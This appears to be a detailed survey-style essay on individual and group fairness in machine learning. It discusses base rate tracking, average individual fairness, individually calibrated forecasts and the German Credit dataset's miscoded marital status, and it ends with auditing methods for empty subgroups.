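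Räz uses the fingerprint example against Binns, who holds that individual fairness always generalises about people with the same features. If everyone's features are unique, the condition lets a system treat each person as a separate case. But this doesn't make the decision any more individual, because a model trained on other people's records still generalises from them, even if none of those people has exactly the applicant's features. Binns's doubt about judging people by earlier cases therefore still applies.

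### Comparing groups by their base rates

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, would keep the idea of similar treatment but apply it to groups. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The lender in the first section meets this requirement. Its average score is 0.50 for men and 0.32 for women, and 50% of the men and 32% of the women would repay, so both differences are 18 points. Half of the requirement, that average scores differ by no more than base rates do, is Dwork and colleagues' condition applied to groups instead of people.

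Eva mainly argues that individuals, unlike groups, do not come with a natural measure of similarity. To choose a distance between individuals, a designer might use an algorithm that finds the features that best predict repayment. But that algorithm could itself be unfair, and testing it for metric fairness would require another distance. Models that predict equally well can also rely on different features, which would give different distances. Dwork and colleagues suggest letting people help choose how a system compares them with others. Eva replies that someone with an optimistic view of race relations might choose a measure that doesn't account for racial bias, and that their choice would not make a biased system fair.

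Base rates avoid these choices, but they can hide what happens inside a group. If the lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified woman and a poorly qualified one, the women's average stays at 0.32, so base rate tracking can't detect the swap. Eva acknowledges this and recommends adding other group measures, such as error rates. Those would reveal many such swaps, but one swap would barely change them. Among 10,000 women of whom 3,200 would repay, wrongly rejecting one more lowers the true positive rate by about 0.03 percentage points. With a suitable distance, metric fairness can expose the swap by comparing the rejected woman with one similar applicant who got a loan.

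Eva's criterion also depends on which groups the auditor compares. If all groups have the same base rate, a classifier that accepts only black men and white women passes a comparison by gender and another by race. For a group of one, the base rate is that person's own label, 0 or 1, so the natural measure of similarity depends on the unknown label.

### Must individual and group fairness conflict?

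Researchers still widely treat individual and group fairness as rivals. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) review the trade-offs between them in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. Binns attributes the conflict to unstated assumptions about why groups differ, and argues that each assumption has both an individual and a group version.

| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual version | Group version |
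|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Distance based on the raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust circumstances | Distance adjusted for group membership | Statistical parity |

Suppose a college concludes that disadvantage lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It can treat an applicant from that group with a score of 1500 as similar to an applicant from outside it with 1600, or it can require equal admission rates. Either way, someone may lose a place to an applicant with a lower raw score and complain. Binns argues that this person is really objecting to the assumption that disadvantage explains the gap. A bank faces the same choice if its clerks have been more lenient with men who pay late than with women who do, because its records then make women look less reliable than they are.

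Individual and group fairness conflict when someone combines a raw distance between people with statistical parity, because the two rest on opposite assumptions. Two group measures can clash for the same reason, as equal false positive rates and equal calibration do in risk scores for defendants. Binns acknowledges that it is hard to agree on how much of a gap is due to injustice, and that there is no clear process for setting a distance.

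Some conflict may remain even if people agree about the causes. The Earthmover result shows that metric fairness guarantees parity only if the adjustment brings the two groups' whole distributions close together, not just their averages. If disadvantage lowers strong students' scores by 50 points and weak students' by 150, adding 100 points to every disadvantaged student's score equalises the averages but overcorrects at the top and undercorrects at the bottom. A college that admits only top scorers would then admit the two groups at different rates, and restoring parity would mean treating applicants with the same adjusted score differently.

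## Can one person have an error rate of their own?

An error rate is an average, so it needs several cases. When one person faces one decision, we can average only over the classifier's randomness, and equalising error rates across people then usually requires a lottery with equal odds. But people often face many decisions, and a forecaster can draw its forecasts at random. Two proposals use these facts to give each person a rate without putting anyone in a group.

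### Averaging over many decisions

In *Average Individual Fairness*, Kearns and colleagues point out that some systems judge the same people again and again. An advertising platform chooses many ads for each user, and New York's centralised match handles each student's applications to several public schools. They assume that both people and tasks come from some distribution, where a task might be predicting who would do well in a particular job. A person's error rate is then

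E(x) = the average over tasks f of P[h(x) ≠ f(x)]

Here f(x) is the right answer for person x on task f, and h is the system's classifier for that task, which may be randomized. The system satisfies average individual fairness if there is a common rate γ such that

P[ |E(x) − γ| > α ] ≤ β

In other words, all but a share β of people have error rates within α of γ.

Suppose four people apply for the same five jobs. The letter A marks a mistake by system A, and B marks a mistake by system B.

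| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Job 5 | Error rate, system A | Error rate, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | | B | | | | 0% | 20% |
| Ben | | | | | B | 0% | 20% |
| Carla | B | | | | | 0% | 20% |
| Dev | A | | A, B | A | | 60% | 20% |

System A makes only three mistakes in 20 decisions, but all of them are about Dev. System B makes four, one about each person, so it satisfies the definition even when α and β are zero. This equality means one more mistake each for Ana, Ben and Carla than under System A. System A can also satisfy the definition if β is 0.25, because one person in four can then have any error rate.

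Average individual fairness is easier to achieve than equal accuracy on each decision. Suppose two applicants look identical to the classifier, but each suits some jobs that the other does not. On any such job, a deterministic classifier is wrong about one of them, but over many jobs its mistakes can be split equally between them. If one applicant suits every job and the other suits none, only a coin toss for everyone equalises their error rates, as with a single decision. Average individual fairness therefore avoids the coin toss only if the classifier misjudges different people on different tasks.

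Kearns and colleagues also define a version for false positives, which counts only the tasks where the right answer for that person is no. Someone who suits nearly every job has few such tasks, so the algorithm needs more tasks overall to estimate their rate.

### Learning to share out the mistakes

The learning algorithm is a game between a learner, which wants accuracy, and an auditor, which wants equal error rates. It runs as follows:

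1. The auditor gives every person in the training data a weight.
2. For each task, the learner trains an ordinary classifier that minimises the weighted number of mistakes. The weights are the same for all tasks.
3. The auditor measures each person's error rate on a fresh batch of tasks. It raises the weights of people whose rates are too high and lowers the weights of those whose rates are too low.
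4. After many rounds, the system's classifier for a task is a random choice among the classifiers that the learner produced for it.

A weight can become negative, which rewards the learner for misclassifying that person. The algorithm can therefore equalise error rates by raising some people's rates.

For a new task, the system trains new classifiers using the weights from every round, which requires the right answers on that task for everyone in the original training group. For example, a new employer would have to know how each of those people would have done in its job.

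Kearns and colleagues proved that the result also holds for new people and new tasks together. With high probability, all but a fraction 2β of people have error rates within 6α of a common rate, and the system is nearly as accurate as the best one that meets the constraint. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes about 1/(ν⁴α⁴) tasks, where ν controls the loss of accuracy. The number of people must be about d/(α²β²) times the number of tasks, where d is the VC dimension of the classifiers. To keep error rates within six percentage points of the common rate, α must be 0.01. Even with ν at 0.1, the formulas then give a trillion tasks and more people than have ever lived. These numbers are enough for the worst case, and much smaller samples may work in practice.

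The main experiment used the Communities and Crime data, with 200 neighbourhoods as the "people". For each neighbourhood, the algorithm used 20 features to predict 50 other census features, which had been converted to yes-or-no values. Each prediction counted as a "decision". Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm met each limit that Kearns and colleagues set on the spread of error rates, but tighter limits raised the average error. Mixing the most accurate model with coin tosses also narrows the spread, but the algorithm achieved the same spread with fewer errors.

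Kearns and colleagues then tested the models on 200 new neighbourhoods and 25 new features. Errors and spread were higher than in training, but the models ranked in the same order, so a designer could still use the training results to choose a trade-off. They describe their theoretical guarantees as vacuous for a dataset this small. The experiment shows that the algorithm can equalise error rates across rows of a table, but the experiment did not follow any person through a series of real decisions.

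### Do people face the same mix of decisions?

The guarantee assumes that everyone's tasks come from one stable distribution, which hiring data give reasons to doubt. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications by scoring how applicants played online games. Applicants submitted 1.24 applications on average, and most submitted only one, so most people's individual error rates would be based on a single decision.

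People also choose where to apply. Bommasani and colleagues had the vendor score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, which shows how often the models would recommend each person if everyone applied everywhere. The least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or 11%. But the sampled applicants had encountered only 1.23 models each on average, so recommendations from the other models may not help them. Similarly, system B has a 20% error rate for Dev over all five jobs, but it is wrong about him every time if he applies only for jobs like Job 3.

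An average over all positions can also hide unfairness in some of them. Overall, the vendor recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American regulators may investigate when it is below 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in about 11% of positions. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications.

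One sign that people have unequal error rates is that decisions fail the same people repeatedly. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if failures were independent. System A fails one in four people on each of jobs 1, 3 and 4, and they are the same people each time. If its failures were independent, it would fail only one person in 64 on all three jobs, so the ratio is 16. If everyone had the same error rate and faced independent tasks, the ratio would be 1. With a single decision-maker, the ratio is always 1, even if the decisions are unfair.

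In the hiring data, the vendor rejected 10% of people who applied to four positions from all four, and 4% of people who applied to ten from all ten. If its decisions had been independent, with the same overall rejection rate of 41.8%, those figures would have been about 3% and one in 6,000. One cause of the difference is that the vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. By contrast, when other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, which did not share a single screening system, about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as independent decisions would produce.

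Applying for the wrong jobs does not fully explain the repeated rejections. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. However, the data do not show who would have done well in the jobs, so some of these rejections may have been correct.

### One decision that matters

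Even when everyone has the same error rate, some people experience more mistakes than others. If the system has a 20% chance of being wrong in each decision and each person faces five independent decisions, about a third of people will experience no mistakes and about a quarter will experience two or more.

If someone faces only one decision, equal error rates give them only the same chance of a mistake as everyone else, and only until we know which decision it is. Once Dev has applied for Job 3, system B is certain to be wrong, so his 20% average no longer helps him. The average also counts every mistake equally, however serious. A person who sees 999 suitable ads and is wrongly refused a mortgage has an error rate of 0.1%. A designer could average only over serious decisions, but most people face few of those.

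Philosophers disagree about whether an equal chance has value in itself. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, mention the view that only final outcomes matter, but they do not rely on it because many theorists think chances matter for fairness. They argue that getting through a screening stage is often worth little to someone who does not get the job. If so, equal error rates across applications may be the wrong target. Four employers may wrongly reject an applicant whom a fifth then hires, while another applicant may lose the only job they could get through a single mistake. Hedden and Raghavan also note that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Spreading mistakes more evenly might therefore change who is unemployed without reducing unemployment.

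### Averaging over random forecasts

Zhao and colleagues need only one outcome per person because they average over the forecaster's own random draws. Individual calibration requires each person's outcome to be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the forecast. If a person's income is already settled, it falls at one fixed percentile of a deterministic forecast, so it cannot meet this requirement. A randomized forecaster can vary the forecast so that the same income falls at different percentiles.

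Suppose a person will earn $40,000. The forecaster draws a random number r between 0 and 1, then issues a bell curve with a standard deviation of $5,000.

| Random number r | Centre of the forecast | Position of the actual income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $46,400 | 10th percentile |
| 0.5 | $40,000 | 50th percentile |
| 0.9 | $33,600 | 90th percentile |

Over many draws, the forecast is too high as often as it is too low, and the income is equally likely to have any position. Write h[x, r](y) for the position of outcome y in the forecast for person x. The table satisfies h[x, r](y) = r, and Zhao and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient for individual calibration. They allow some error:

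P[ |h[x, r](y) − r| ≥ ε ] ≤ δ

An auditor can check this with one outcome per person because the forecaster's r is recorded. For example, an auditor who tests 7,500 people and finds no gap of 0.01 or more can be 95% confident that such gaps occur in at most 0.04% of cases. Zhao and colleagues' theorem then implies that all but 1% of people have a calibration error of at most 0.05, out of a possible 0.5.

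This also protects groups that nobody named in advance. In the same example, any group that makes up at least a fifth of the population has an error of at most 0.10. For a group that makes up 2%, the limit on error is above 0.5, so the guarantee is useless.

To train such a forecaster, Zhao and colleagues give a neural network both the person's features and r. The network returns the centre and width of a bell curve, and training minimises

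(1 − w) × the average of |h[x, r](y) − r| + w × the average negative log-likelihood

The first part rewards calibration, and the second rewards sharpness, meaning forecasts that concentrate their probability near the actual outcome. Ordinary training corresponds to w = 1.

### Crime rates and a simulated bank

Zhao and colleagues trained forecasters to predict crime rates in the Communities and Crime data, varying the weight placed on calibration. Forecasters trained with more weight on calibration were less sharp, but better calibrated on the worst fifth of the test data and on the worst recognisable group. Recognisable groups included communities above or below the median on one or two features. With ordinary training, the worst-calibrated group was communities with many Black residents and many small homes. A standard correction after training improved calibration on average but not for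 the worst groups. These tests measure calibration only for groups, because a single community's calibration error can't be measured from one outcome.

They also simulated a bank that approves a customer if the forecast gives at most a 25% chance that the customer's creditworthiness is below a threshold. Some simulated customers applied at random. Others knew their own creditworthiness and used earlier customers' results to predict whether applying would benefit them. Individually calibrated forecasts made the bank do worse when customers applied at random, but better when customers tried to exploit its mistakes. These forecasts keep changing, so an unqualified customer cannot rely on getting one that is too high.

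With perfect individual calibration, the bank approves each unqualified customer at most 25% of the time. Zhao and colleagues describe this limit as the share of approvals that are mistakes, but that share would be 100% if only unqualified customers applied. The simulation suited the method because creditworthiness was another model's estimate plus a little noise, so the features almost determined it.

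*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) also uses randomized classifiers where people respond strategically. It examines whether such a classifier, if it is fair to individuals, can also achieve statistical parity between groups.

### Calibrated but useless

A forecaster can satisfy the condition without using any information about the people whose incomes it predicts. Suppose it gives everybody a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, centred at plus $12.8 million when r is 0.1 and minus $12.8 million when r is 0.9. An income of $40,000 is close to zero on that scale, so its position in the curve is always within 0.002 of r. Zhao and colleagues construct a forecaster of this kind, which is why they require sharpness separately.

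But it is hard for a sharp forecast to meet the condition. If a forecast with a standard deviation of $5,000 must place the income within 0.01 of r, then at r = 0.5 its centre must be within about $125 of the truth. The forecaster must already be able to predict the income almost exactly, and then hide that knowledge with random shifts. If chance decides whether a person earns $30,000 or $50,000, no forecaster can predict the income that closely. To keep both incomes within 0.05 of r, a bell curve needs a standard deviation of about $80,000, eight times the true one. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend the method for outcomes that are almost deterministic.

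Averaging the forecasts over all values of r removes the calibration. Under the condition, the actual income's average position is exactly 0.5, so the averaged forecast always has the actual income as its median. In the $40,000 example, the averaged forecast is more informative to the person than a random draw, but its calibration error is 0.25 because the position never varies.

Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, object that the only forecaster Zhao and colleagues supply that is guaranteed to meet the condition is a trivial one. They also argue that the impossibility proof for deterministic forecasters depends on outcomes having no randomness. The second objection is weak, because the proof also works if outcomes are slightly random. Their own deterministic method first predicts each person's outcome, then estimates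 the likely errors from those of similar people. It succeeds by assuming smoothness, so the data it needs also grow quickly with the number of features. On three sets of American medical spending data, one version had a calibration error of about 0.04 on adversarially chosen groups, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the best established method tested.

Predictions do not have to be randomized when the groups are named in advance. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) converts a randomized predictor into a deterministic one by dividing profiles into cells, drawing one random number for each cell and keeping it permanently. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) notes that deterministic predictors can therefore match the best possible sample size for multicalibration. The conversion works because the errors it introduces nearly cancel across the many cells in a group, but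 one person falls in a single cell, so nothing cancels their error.

### What the person learns

| | Average individual fairness | Randomized forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over | Many tasks | Many random draws |
| Promise to the person | The system is wrong about you about as often as about others | Your forecast is as likely to be too high as too low |
| Still unknown | Whether this decision is wrong | Whether this draw is too high or too low |
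| Useless system that passes | A coin toss on every task | A very wide random forecast |

An applicant could compare the mistakes made about her with those made about other people, if she faced enough decisions and eventually learned the right answers. It is harder for her to benefit from the random draws, because a bank normally draws one forecast and acts on it. A qualified applicant who gets an unlucky draw loses the loan, even if she would have been approved on other draws.

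*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) proposes actual compensation, through a bet with the forecaster. Suppose a patient gains $10 if a treatment works and loses $2 if it doesn't, and a forecaster gives it a 50% chance. Her expected gain is $4, but the forecast may be wrong for her, so she agrees to pay the forecaster $6 if the treatment works and receive $6 if it fails. Either way she ends up with $4. The bet is fair by the forecaster's own figures, so a forecaster who believes them should accept it.

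If her true chance is only 10%, the forecaster loses $4.80 on average from this bet. But it bets with many people, and Zhao and Ermon give an algorithm that adjusts its forecasts and stated margins of error after each gain or loss. In the long run its average loss falls to zero, even if some people bet only to exploit it. Only the forecaster has to rely on averages across people, while each person gets the forecast value of her own decision, within the stated margin. This works only for harms that money can make good, since the patient is sure of her $4 but the treatment may still fail.

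## What can be done when the subgroup has no members?

An auditor can examine one decision when a group has a single applicant, but none when the group is empty. If a lender's records contain no single women, for example, their acceptance rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A measure that weights each group's gap by the group's share of applicants gives an empty group a weight of zero, so every lender passes the test for that group.

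Balashankar and Lees ask what to do when a subgroup has no members in the data, including when it has none outside the data either. They conclude that no model, however complex, can then be fully fair with respect to the attributes concerned. This is not quite right, because nobody can break a promise to treat single women fairly while there are none. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the system would treat the first single woman to apply, who may do so as soon as tomorrow.

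### Collect data first, then compare and judge

Balashankar and Lees recommend collecting more data on the groups that need it. Where that is not feasible, they recommend metric fairness together with human intervention.

To find out which groups need more data, they start from Rothblum and Yona's result that the sample needed for approximate metric fairness grows with r², where r measures how flexible a family of rules is. They estimate r separately for each group:

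1. Train a logistic regression, which scores people by adding up weighted features, on the members of that group alone. Choose how tightly to restrain the weights by testing different settings on held-out members.
2. Find the group member whose features have the greatest length, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Multiply that length by the length of the model's list of weights. The result is r.

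The sample-size formula contains an unknown constant, so Balashankar and Lees can't calculate how many people each group needs. They can only rank the groups by how many people they need and compare that with the ranking by size. They did this for two standard datasets, Adult (American incomes) and German Credit (bank loans). In the table, rank 1 is the lowest.

| Dataset | Group, as the paper labels it | People | Rank by size | Rank by data needed |
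|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Black women | 2,129 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult | White women | 8,642 | 3 | 3 |
| Adult | Black men | 2,616 | 2 | 4 |
| Adult | White men | 19,174 | 4 | 2 |
| German Credit | Separated men | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| German Credit | Separated or married women | 310 | 3 | 4 |
| German Credit | Single men | 548 | 4 | 2 |
| German Credit | Married men | 92 | 2 | 1 |

Balashankar and Lees recommend collecting more data where the two rankings disagree. In the Adult data, for example, Black men need the most data but are the second-smallest group.

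Matching ranks would not show that any group has enough data, since the order would be the same if every group needed 100 times as many people. The estimates also depend heavily on the model fitted to each group. The paper's figures imply that Black men need about 860 times as much data as Black women, which probably reflects how tightly the method restrained each model's weights more than any difference between the people. The 92 married men seem to need the least data, but the weights in their model are almost zero. Such a model gives everyone nearly the same score, so it easily satisfies metric fairness but has learned almost nothing.

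The paper does give an absolute number for a different goal, which is a low error rate in every group. With d features and k groups, an algorithm may need at least dk(1 − δ)/(4ε) people in the worst case to keep the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For the German data, with 61 features after encoding and four groups, this is about 1,160 people for an error of 5% at 95% confidence. The dataset has only 1,000. (The paper's own figure omits the division by four, which would make it about 4,600.)

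Neither calculation helps with an empty group. Without members there is no model to train, so the group gets no rank.

### The single women who were there all along

Balashankar and Lees use single women in the German Credit data as their example of an empty group. The data covers people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. The original documentation, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), lists five codes for the combination of marital status and sex. Nobody in the data has the fifth code, "female: single".

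But the documentation was wrong. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version in 2019. According to Szepannek and Lübke (2021), in *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models*, 11 of the 20 features needed correcting. One feature's labels were swapped, so 96% of the borrowers appeared to be foreign workers. The marital status codes changed as follows.

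| Code | People | Original meaning | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Non-single women and single men |
| 3 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women |
| 5 | 0 | Single women | No such code |

The 92 people whom Balashankar and Lees call married men are therefore the single women. The group sizes confirm this. In *Mitigating Credit Risk in Banking*, a workshop on the corrected file, Raco counts 50, 310, 548 and 92 people for codes 1 to 4, the same numbers as in Balashankar and Lees' table. The group that Balashankar and Lees thought was missing was in the data, and their method ranked it as needing the least additional data.

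A simple check could have raised suspicion. By the original codes, 310 of the 1,000 borrowers were women and 548 were single. If sex and marital status were unrelated, about 170 borrowers would be single women. The data had none, which suggests a cause other than chance.

The correction does not reveal everyone's sex, because code 2 includes both single men and women who are not single. Under the corrected table, there could be anywhere from 92 to 402 women. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) also warns that the code table does not list widowed women in any female category, which makes them another missing group.

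Researchers have reached incompatible counts of women and men from the same column. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) follows the original codes and counts 310 women and 690 men. Raco uses the corrected data but treats everyone with code 2 as a man, which leaves only 92 women.

Such mistakes can hide unfairness. Suppose a lender approves 80% of men and 50% of women, and half of the people with code 2 are women. An auditor who follows the original codes will find approval rates of 65% for people recorded as women and 76% for people recorded as men, a gap of 11 percentage points instead of the real 30.

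German Credit was the third most popular dataset in Fabris and colleagues' survey of fairness research, and papers were still repeating the error in 2026. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) builds its group of women partly from the category "female single", which is empty in the original file. Three other 2026 papers, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* and *Fairness Auditing*, also use gender as a protected attribute in this dataset. *findr* (2026) uses the corrected version and compares borrowers by age. The original dataset's web page still gives the old codes and doesn't mention the correction.

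### Why a group can be empty

An empty row looks the same whatever caused it, but the right response depends on the cause.

| Why there are no members | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sample missed them | A group of one in 1,000 in a sample of 1,000 | Recruit members directly |
| Nobody recorded the group | Widowed women in the corrected German codes | Add the question or category |
| Someone miscoded them | Single women in the original German codes | Check the source records |
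| Past decisions excluded them | Applicants whom a bank always refuses | Accept some and record what happens |
| Such people cannot exist | A 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience | Leave the group out of the audit |

A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up one person in 1,000. If the sample contains no members of the group, the auditor can be 95% confident that the group's share of the population is below about 0.3%. But the sample can't show how the system would treat the group's members.

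Researchers can also make small groups disappear by merging categories. The four Adult groups in Balashankar and Lees' table add up to 32,561 people, the size of the whole dataset according to *FairLint-DL* (2026). The dataset also has other racial categories, such as Asian and Pacific Islander, so the table's "Black" groups seem to include everyone who is not white. An audit of those groups could not detect a problem that affected only Asian women.

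If a subgroup is empty because of a coding error, collecting more data under the same codes repeats the error. In a second example from the German data, the original code table lists vacation loans with the note "does not exist?", and nobody has that code. In the corrected table, the unused code means education, and nine people borrowed for a vacation. Someone had to check old German documents to find this out, because no statistical method could have shown it.

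Past decisions are harder to correct for. As Fabris and colleagues explain, the German data include only people whom a bank clerk considered creditworthy and who received a loan. If the clerks had refused all single women, the file would look the same as if none had applied, and more loan records from the same bank would not add any. Records of refused applications would show that these women had applied, but not whether they would have repaid. To learn that, the bank has to lend to some of them. It could approve a random 2% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would need an average of 50 such applicants to learn one outcome.

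If a group cannot exist, no one can be harmed by unfair treatment of it. But some groups are impossible only for a time. In the 1970s, German law did not allow two women to marry, but it has since 2017. A lender that reuses an old list of possible profiles could overlook people whose profiles have since become possible.

### Similar people and invented applicants

Balashankar and Lees' alternative to more data is approximate metric fairness, which limits how often two randomly drawn people are treated too differently. A random pair can't include someone who isn't in the population, so a system could be set to refuse all single women and still meet this standard if the population had none. The guarantee therefore does not cover subgroups with no members, the case for which they recommend it.

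The original condition of Dwork and colleagues is more useful here if it covers every possible profile, including those nobody has. It then limits how the lender may treat the first single woman who applies, based on how it treats people similar to her. Suppose she is at a distance of 0.10 from a married woman with a 60% chance of a loan, and 0.15 from a single man with an 80% chance. The first comparison requires her chance to be between 50% and 70%, and the second requires it to be between 65% and 95%. Her chance must therefore be between 65% and 70%, even though the lender has no records of single women.

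The answer depends on how the distance between people is measured. Balashankar and Lees use a measure that ignores sensitive attributes, so an unmarried woman is at distance zero from a married man with the same finances, and the lender must give both the same chance of a loan. The rule is clear, but as Binns argues, a good measure would account for any obstacles that women face and men do not.

An auditor can test the condition with invented applicants. The auditor could take 1,000 real applications, change each applicant to a single woman, leave everything else the same, and see how the system's answers change. This takes only 1,000 extra queries.

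Such a test can reveal treatment that nobody chose. Suppose a model has a yes-or-no column for each combination of sex and marital status in its training data, except for divorced men, who serve as the baseline. If the data included no single women, a single woman who applied would have a "no" in every column, and the model would score her the same as a divorced man with the same finances. Other software might reject her application as invalid.

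The test shows only how the system responds to a code, so the code has to mean what the auditor thinks it means. *FairLint-DL*, which presents a tool for finding unfairness in software, reports individual discrimination for nearly every one of 200 German Credit applicants, even though the ratio between group acceptance rates is 0.94, above the 0.8 required by the American four-fifths rule. One of the two protected attributes in this test was sex, but the column used for it does not record sex reliably, so the result can't show how the model would treat a man and a woman who were otherwise alike.

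A company could also pass the test and then change its system. *Fairness Auditing* examines this risk by calculating the most biased classifier that would still give the same answer to every audit question. If the audit includes no single women, real or invented, the company can treat them however it likes without contradicting any of its answers. Even an honest company's answers about invented applicants show only whether it treats people consistently. Invented applicants never repay or default, so the auditor cannot learn whether the decisions were right.

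### Comparing a person with a hypothetical self

Changing only the sex on an application may be unrealistic, because if a woman had been a man, her income and savings might have been different too. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that she get the same decision she would have got as a man, with any such differences included. This compares one person with a hypothetical version of herself, so it does not require a group of similar people.

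Szepannek and Lübke describe the calculation in three steps. These require a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what affects what. Suppose women have average savings of $2,000 and men $3,000, and in the model a person's savings are their group's average plus a personal part that does not depend on sex.

1. Work out the personal part. A woman with savings of $3,000 has $1,000 more than the average woman.
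2. Change her sex in the model, which raises the group average to $3,000.
3. Add the personal part back. As a man, she would have had $4,000. The auditor then checks whether the lender would make the same decision for that amount.

The data do not show whether the model is right. Suppose half of women have $1,000 in savings and half have $3,000, while half of men have $2,000 and half have $4,000. The lender approves anyone with at least $3,000. In the model above, people keep their rank, so a woman with low savings would also have had low savings as a man. A second model reverses the ranks, perhaps because the habits that help a woman save in her circumstances would hold her back in a man's.

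| A woman's savings | Decision | Savings as a man if ranks stay the same | Decision | Savings as a man if ranks reverse | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Refuse | $2,000 | Refuse | $4,000 | Approve |
| $3,000 | Approve | $4,000 | Approve | $2,000 | Refuse |

The lender is fair to every woman in the first model and to none in the second. The two models make the same predictions about women's and men's savings, so no amount of data on savings could show which is true. The second model may seem far-fetched, but the auditor needs knowledge from outside the data to reject it.

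A realistic model requires many such assumptions. Gupta and colleagues use eight equations for a set of artificial loan data. The equations specify, among other things, how gender affects education, income, and the size and length of a loan.

Szepannek and Lübke tested a simple version of the method on the corrected German data. Because sex cannot be recovered, they replaced that column with an invented gender linked to the state of each borrower's current account. Their method subtracts the part of the account information that gender predicts and uses the rest. They measured the difference in acceptance rates with an index for which 0.25 is a common warning level. When the link between gender and account was moderate, the method reduced the index from 0.32 to 0.04. The model separated good borrowers from bad ones about as well as before. However, the test included only 300 people, so a small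 loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

Under this method, a woman without a current account in the same example loses 34 points, while a man without one loses 13. Szepannek and Lübke acknowledge that this may be hard to explain to customers, who may have a legal right to an explanation. They had also created the link between gender and account themselves, so the experiment could not show whether the method works when the causal model is wrong.

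To work out what a single man's savings would have been if he were a woman, the auditor needs the average savings of single women. If the data include no single women, the auditor has to assume that sex affects single people's savings the same way it affects married people's.

### Predicting the missing group from the others

Under the same assumption, a regression can directly estimate the rate for a subgroup with no members. Suppose a bank has made 10,000 decisions about each of three groups, with the following approval rates.

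| | Married | Single |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 80% | 50% |
| Women | 40% | No data |

Single men have an approval rate 30 points below that of married men. A regression that adds the effects of sex and marital status assumes the same difference for women, so it predicts a rate of 10% for single women. But if the bank counts a husband's debts against his wife, marriage would hurt women's chances, and single women might have an approval rate of 60%.

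We can see why the data don't help by writing the approval rate, in percentage points, as

rate = a + b × (woman) + c × (single) + e × (woman and single)

where each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The three known rates give a = 80, b = −40 and c = −30. Only single women are affected by e, so it could be anything from −10 to 90, which corresponds to a rate between 0% and 100%. The simple regression sets e to zero.

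The usual margin of error does not account for the possibility that e is wrong. With 10,000 decisions per group, it is only 1.6 percentage points, so the regression would give a range of 8% to 12% when the true rate might be 60%. Even without an extra effect for single women, the prediction depends on the scale on which effects are added. Logistic regression adds them to the logarithm of the odds instead of to the rate, and predicts 14%.

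Combined effects like e are not an exotic possibility. In Gupta and colleagues' artificial loan data, education directly raises income for only one gender.

With more attributes, an auditor can test the assumption in part. The auditor hides a group whose rate is known, predicts that rate from the other groups, and repeats this for every such group. The prediction for the empty group is more believable if these predictions are usually close, but deserves little trust if they are often wrong by 20 points. Even if they are close, the empty group may still be an exception, particularly if it is empty because the bank treats its members differently.

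A Bayesian estimate has the same limits, because with no members to learn from, it is just the prior. The default prior of the size-adaptive test gives a range of 2.5% to 97.5% for the approval rate, which at least reflects how little the auditor knows. A prior based on the other groups would give a narrower range, but only by assuming that the missing group resembles them.

### What a human reviewer can add

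Balashankar and Lees propose human intervention as a last resort. Most of the interventions they describe involve the data, such as correcting a biased sample or finding more members of a group. They also suggest having people judge fairness case by case when a group is too small, but they do not test whether people do this well.

A reviewer can do things that none of the statistical methods can. When the first single woman applies, a reviewer can ask about her circumstances, look at documents the form doesn't ask for, and give her reasons she can dispute. A reviewer can also ask why the bank has no records of women like her.

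The German Credit data provide some evidence for that last kind of review. Fabris and colleagues point out that data from a regional German bank in which most people are foreign workers should look strange to anyone who thinks about it. Someone who knew the country could notice this, but an algorithm would perform equally well if the labels were swapped. However, the labels were not corrected until 25 years after the dataset's release, so human scrutiny is not reliable unless it is someone's job.

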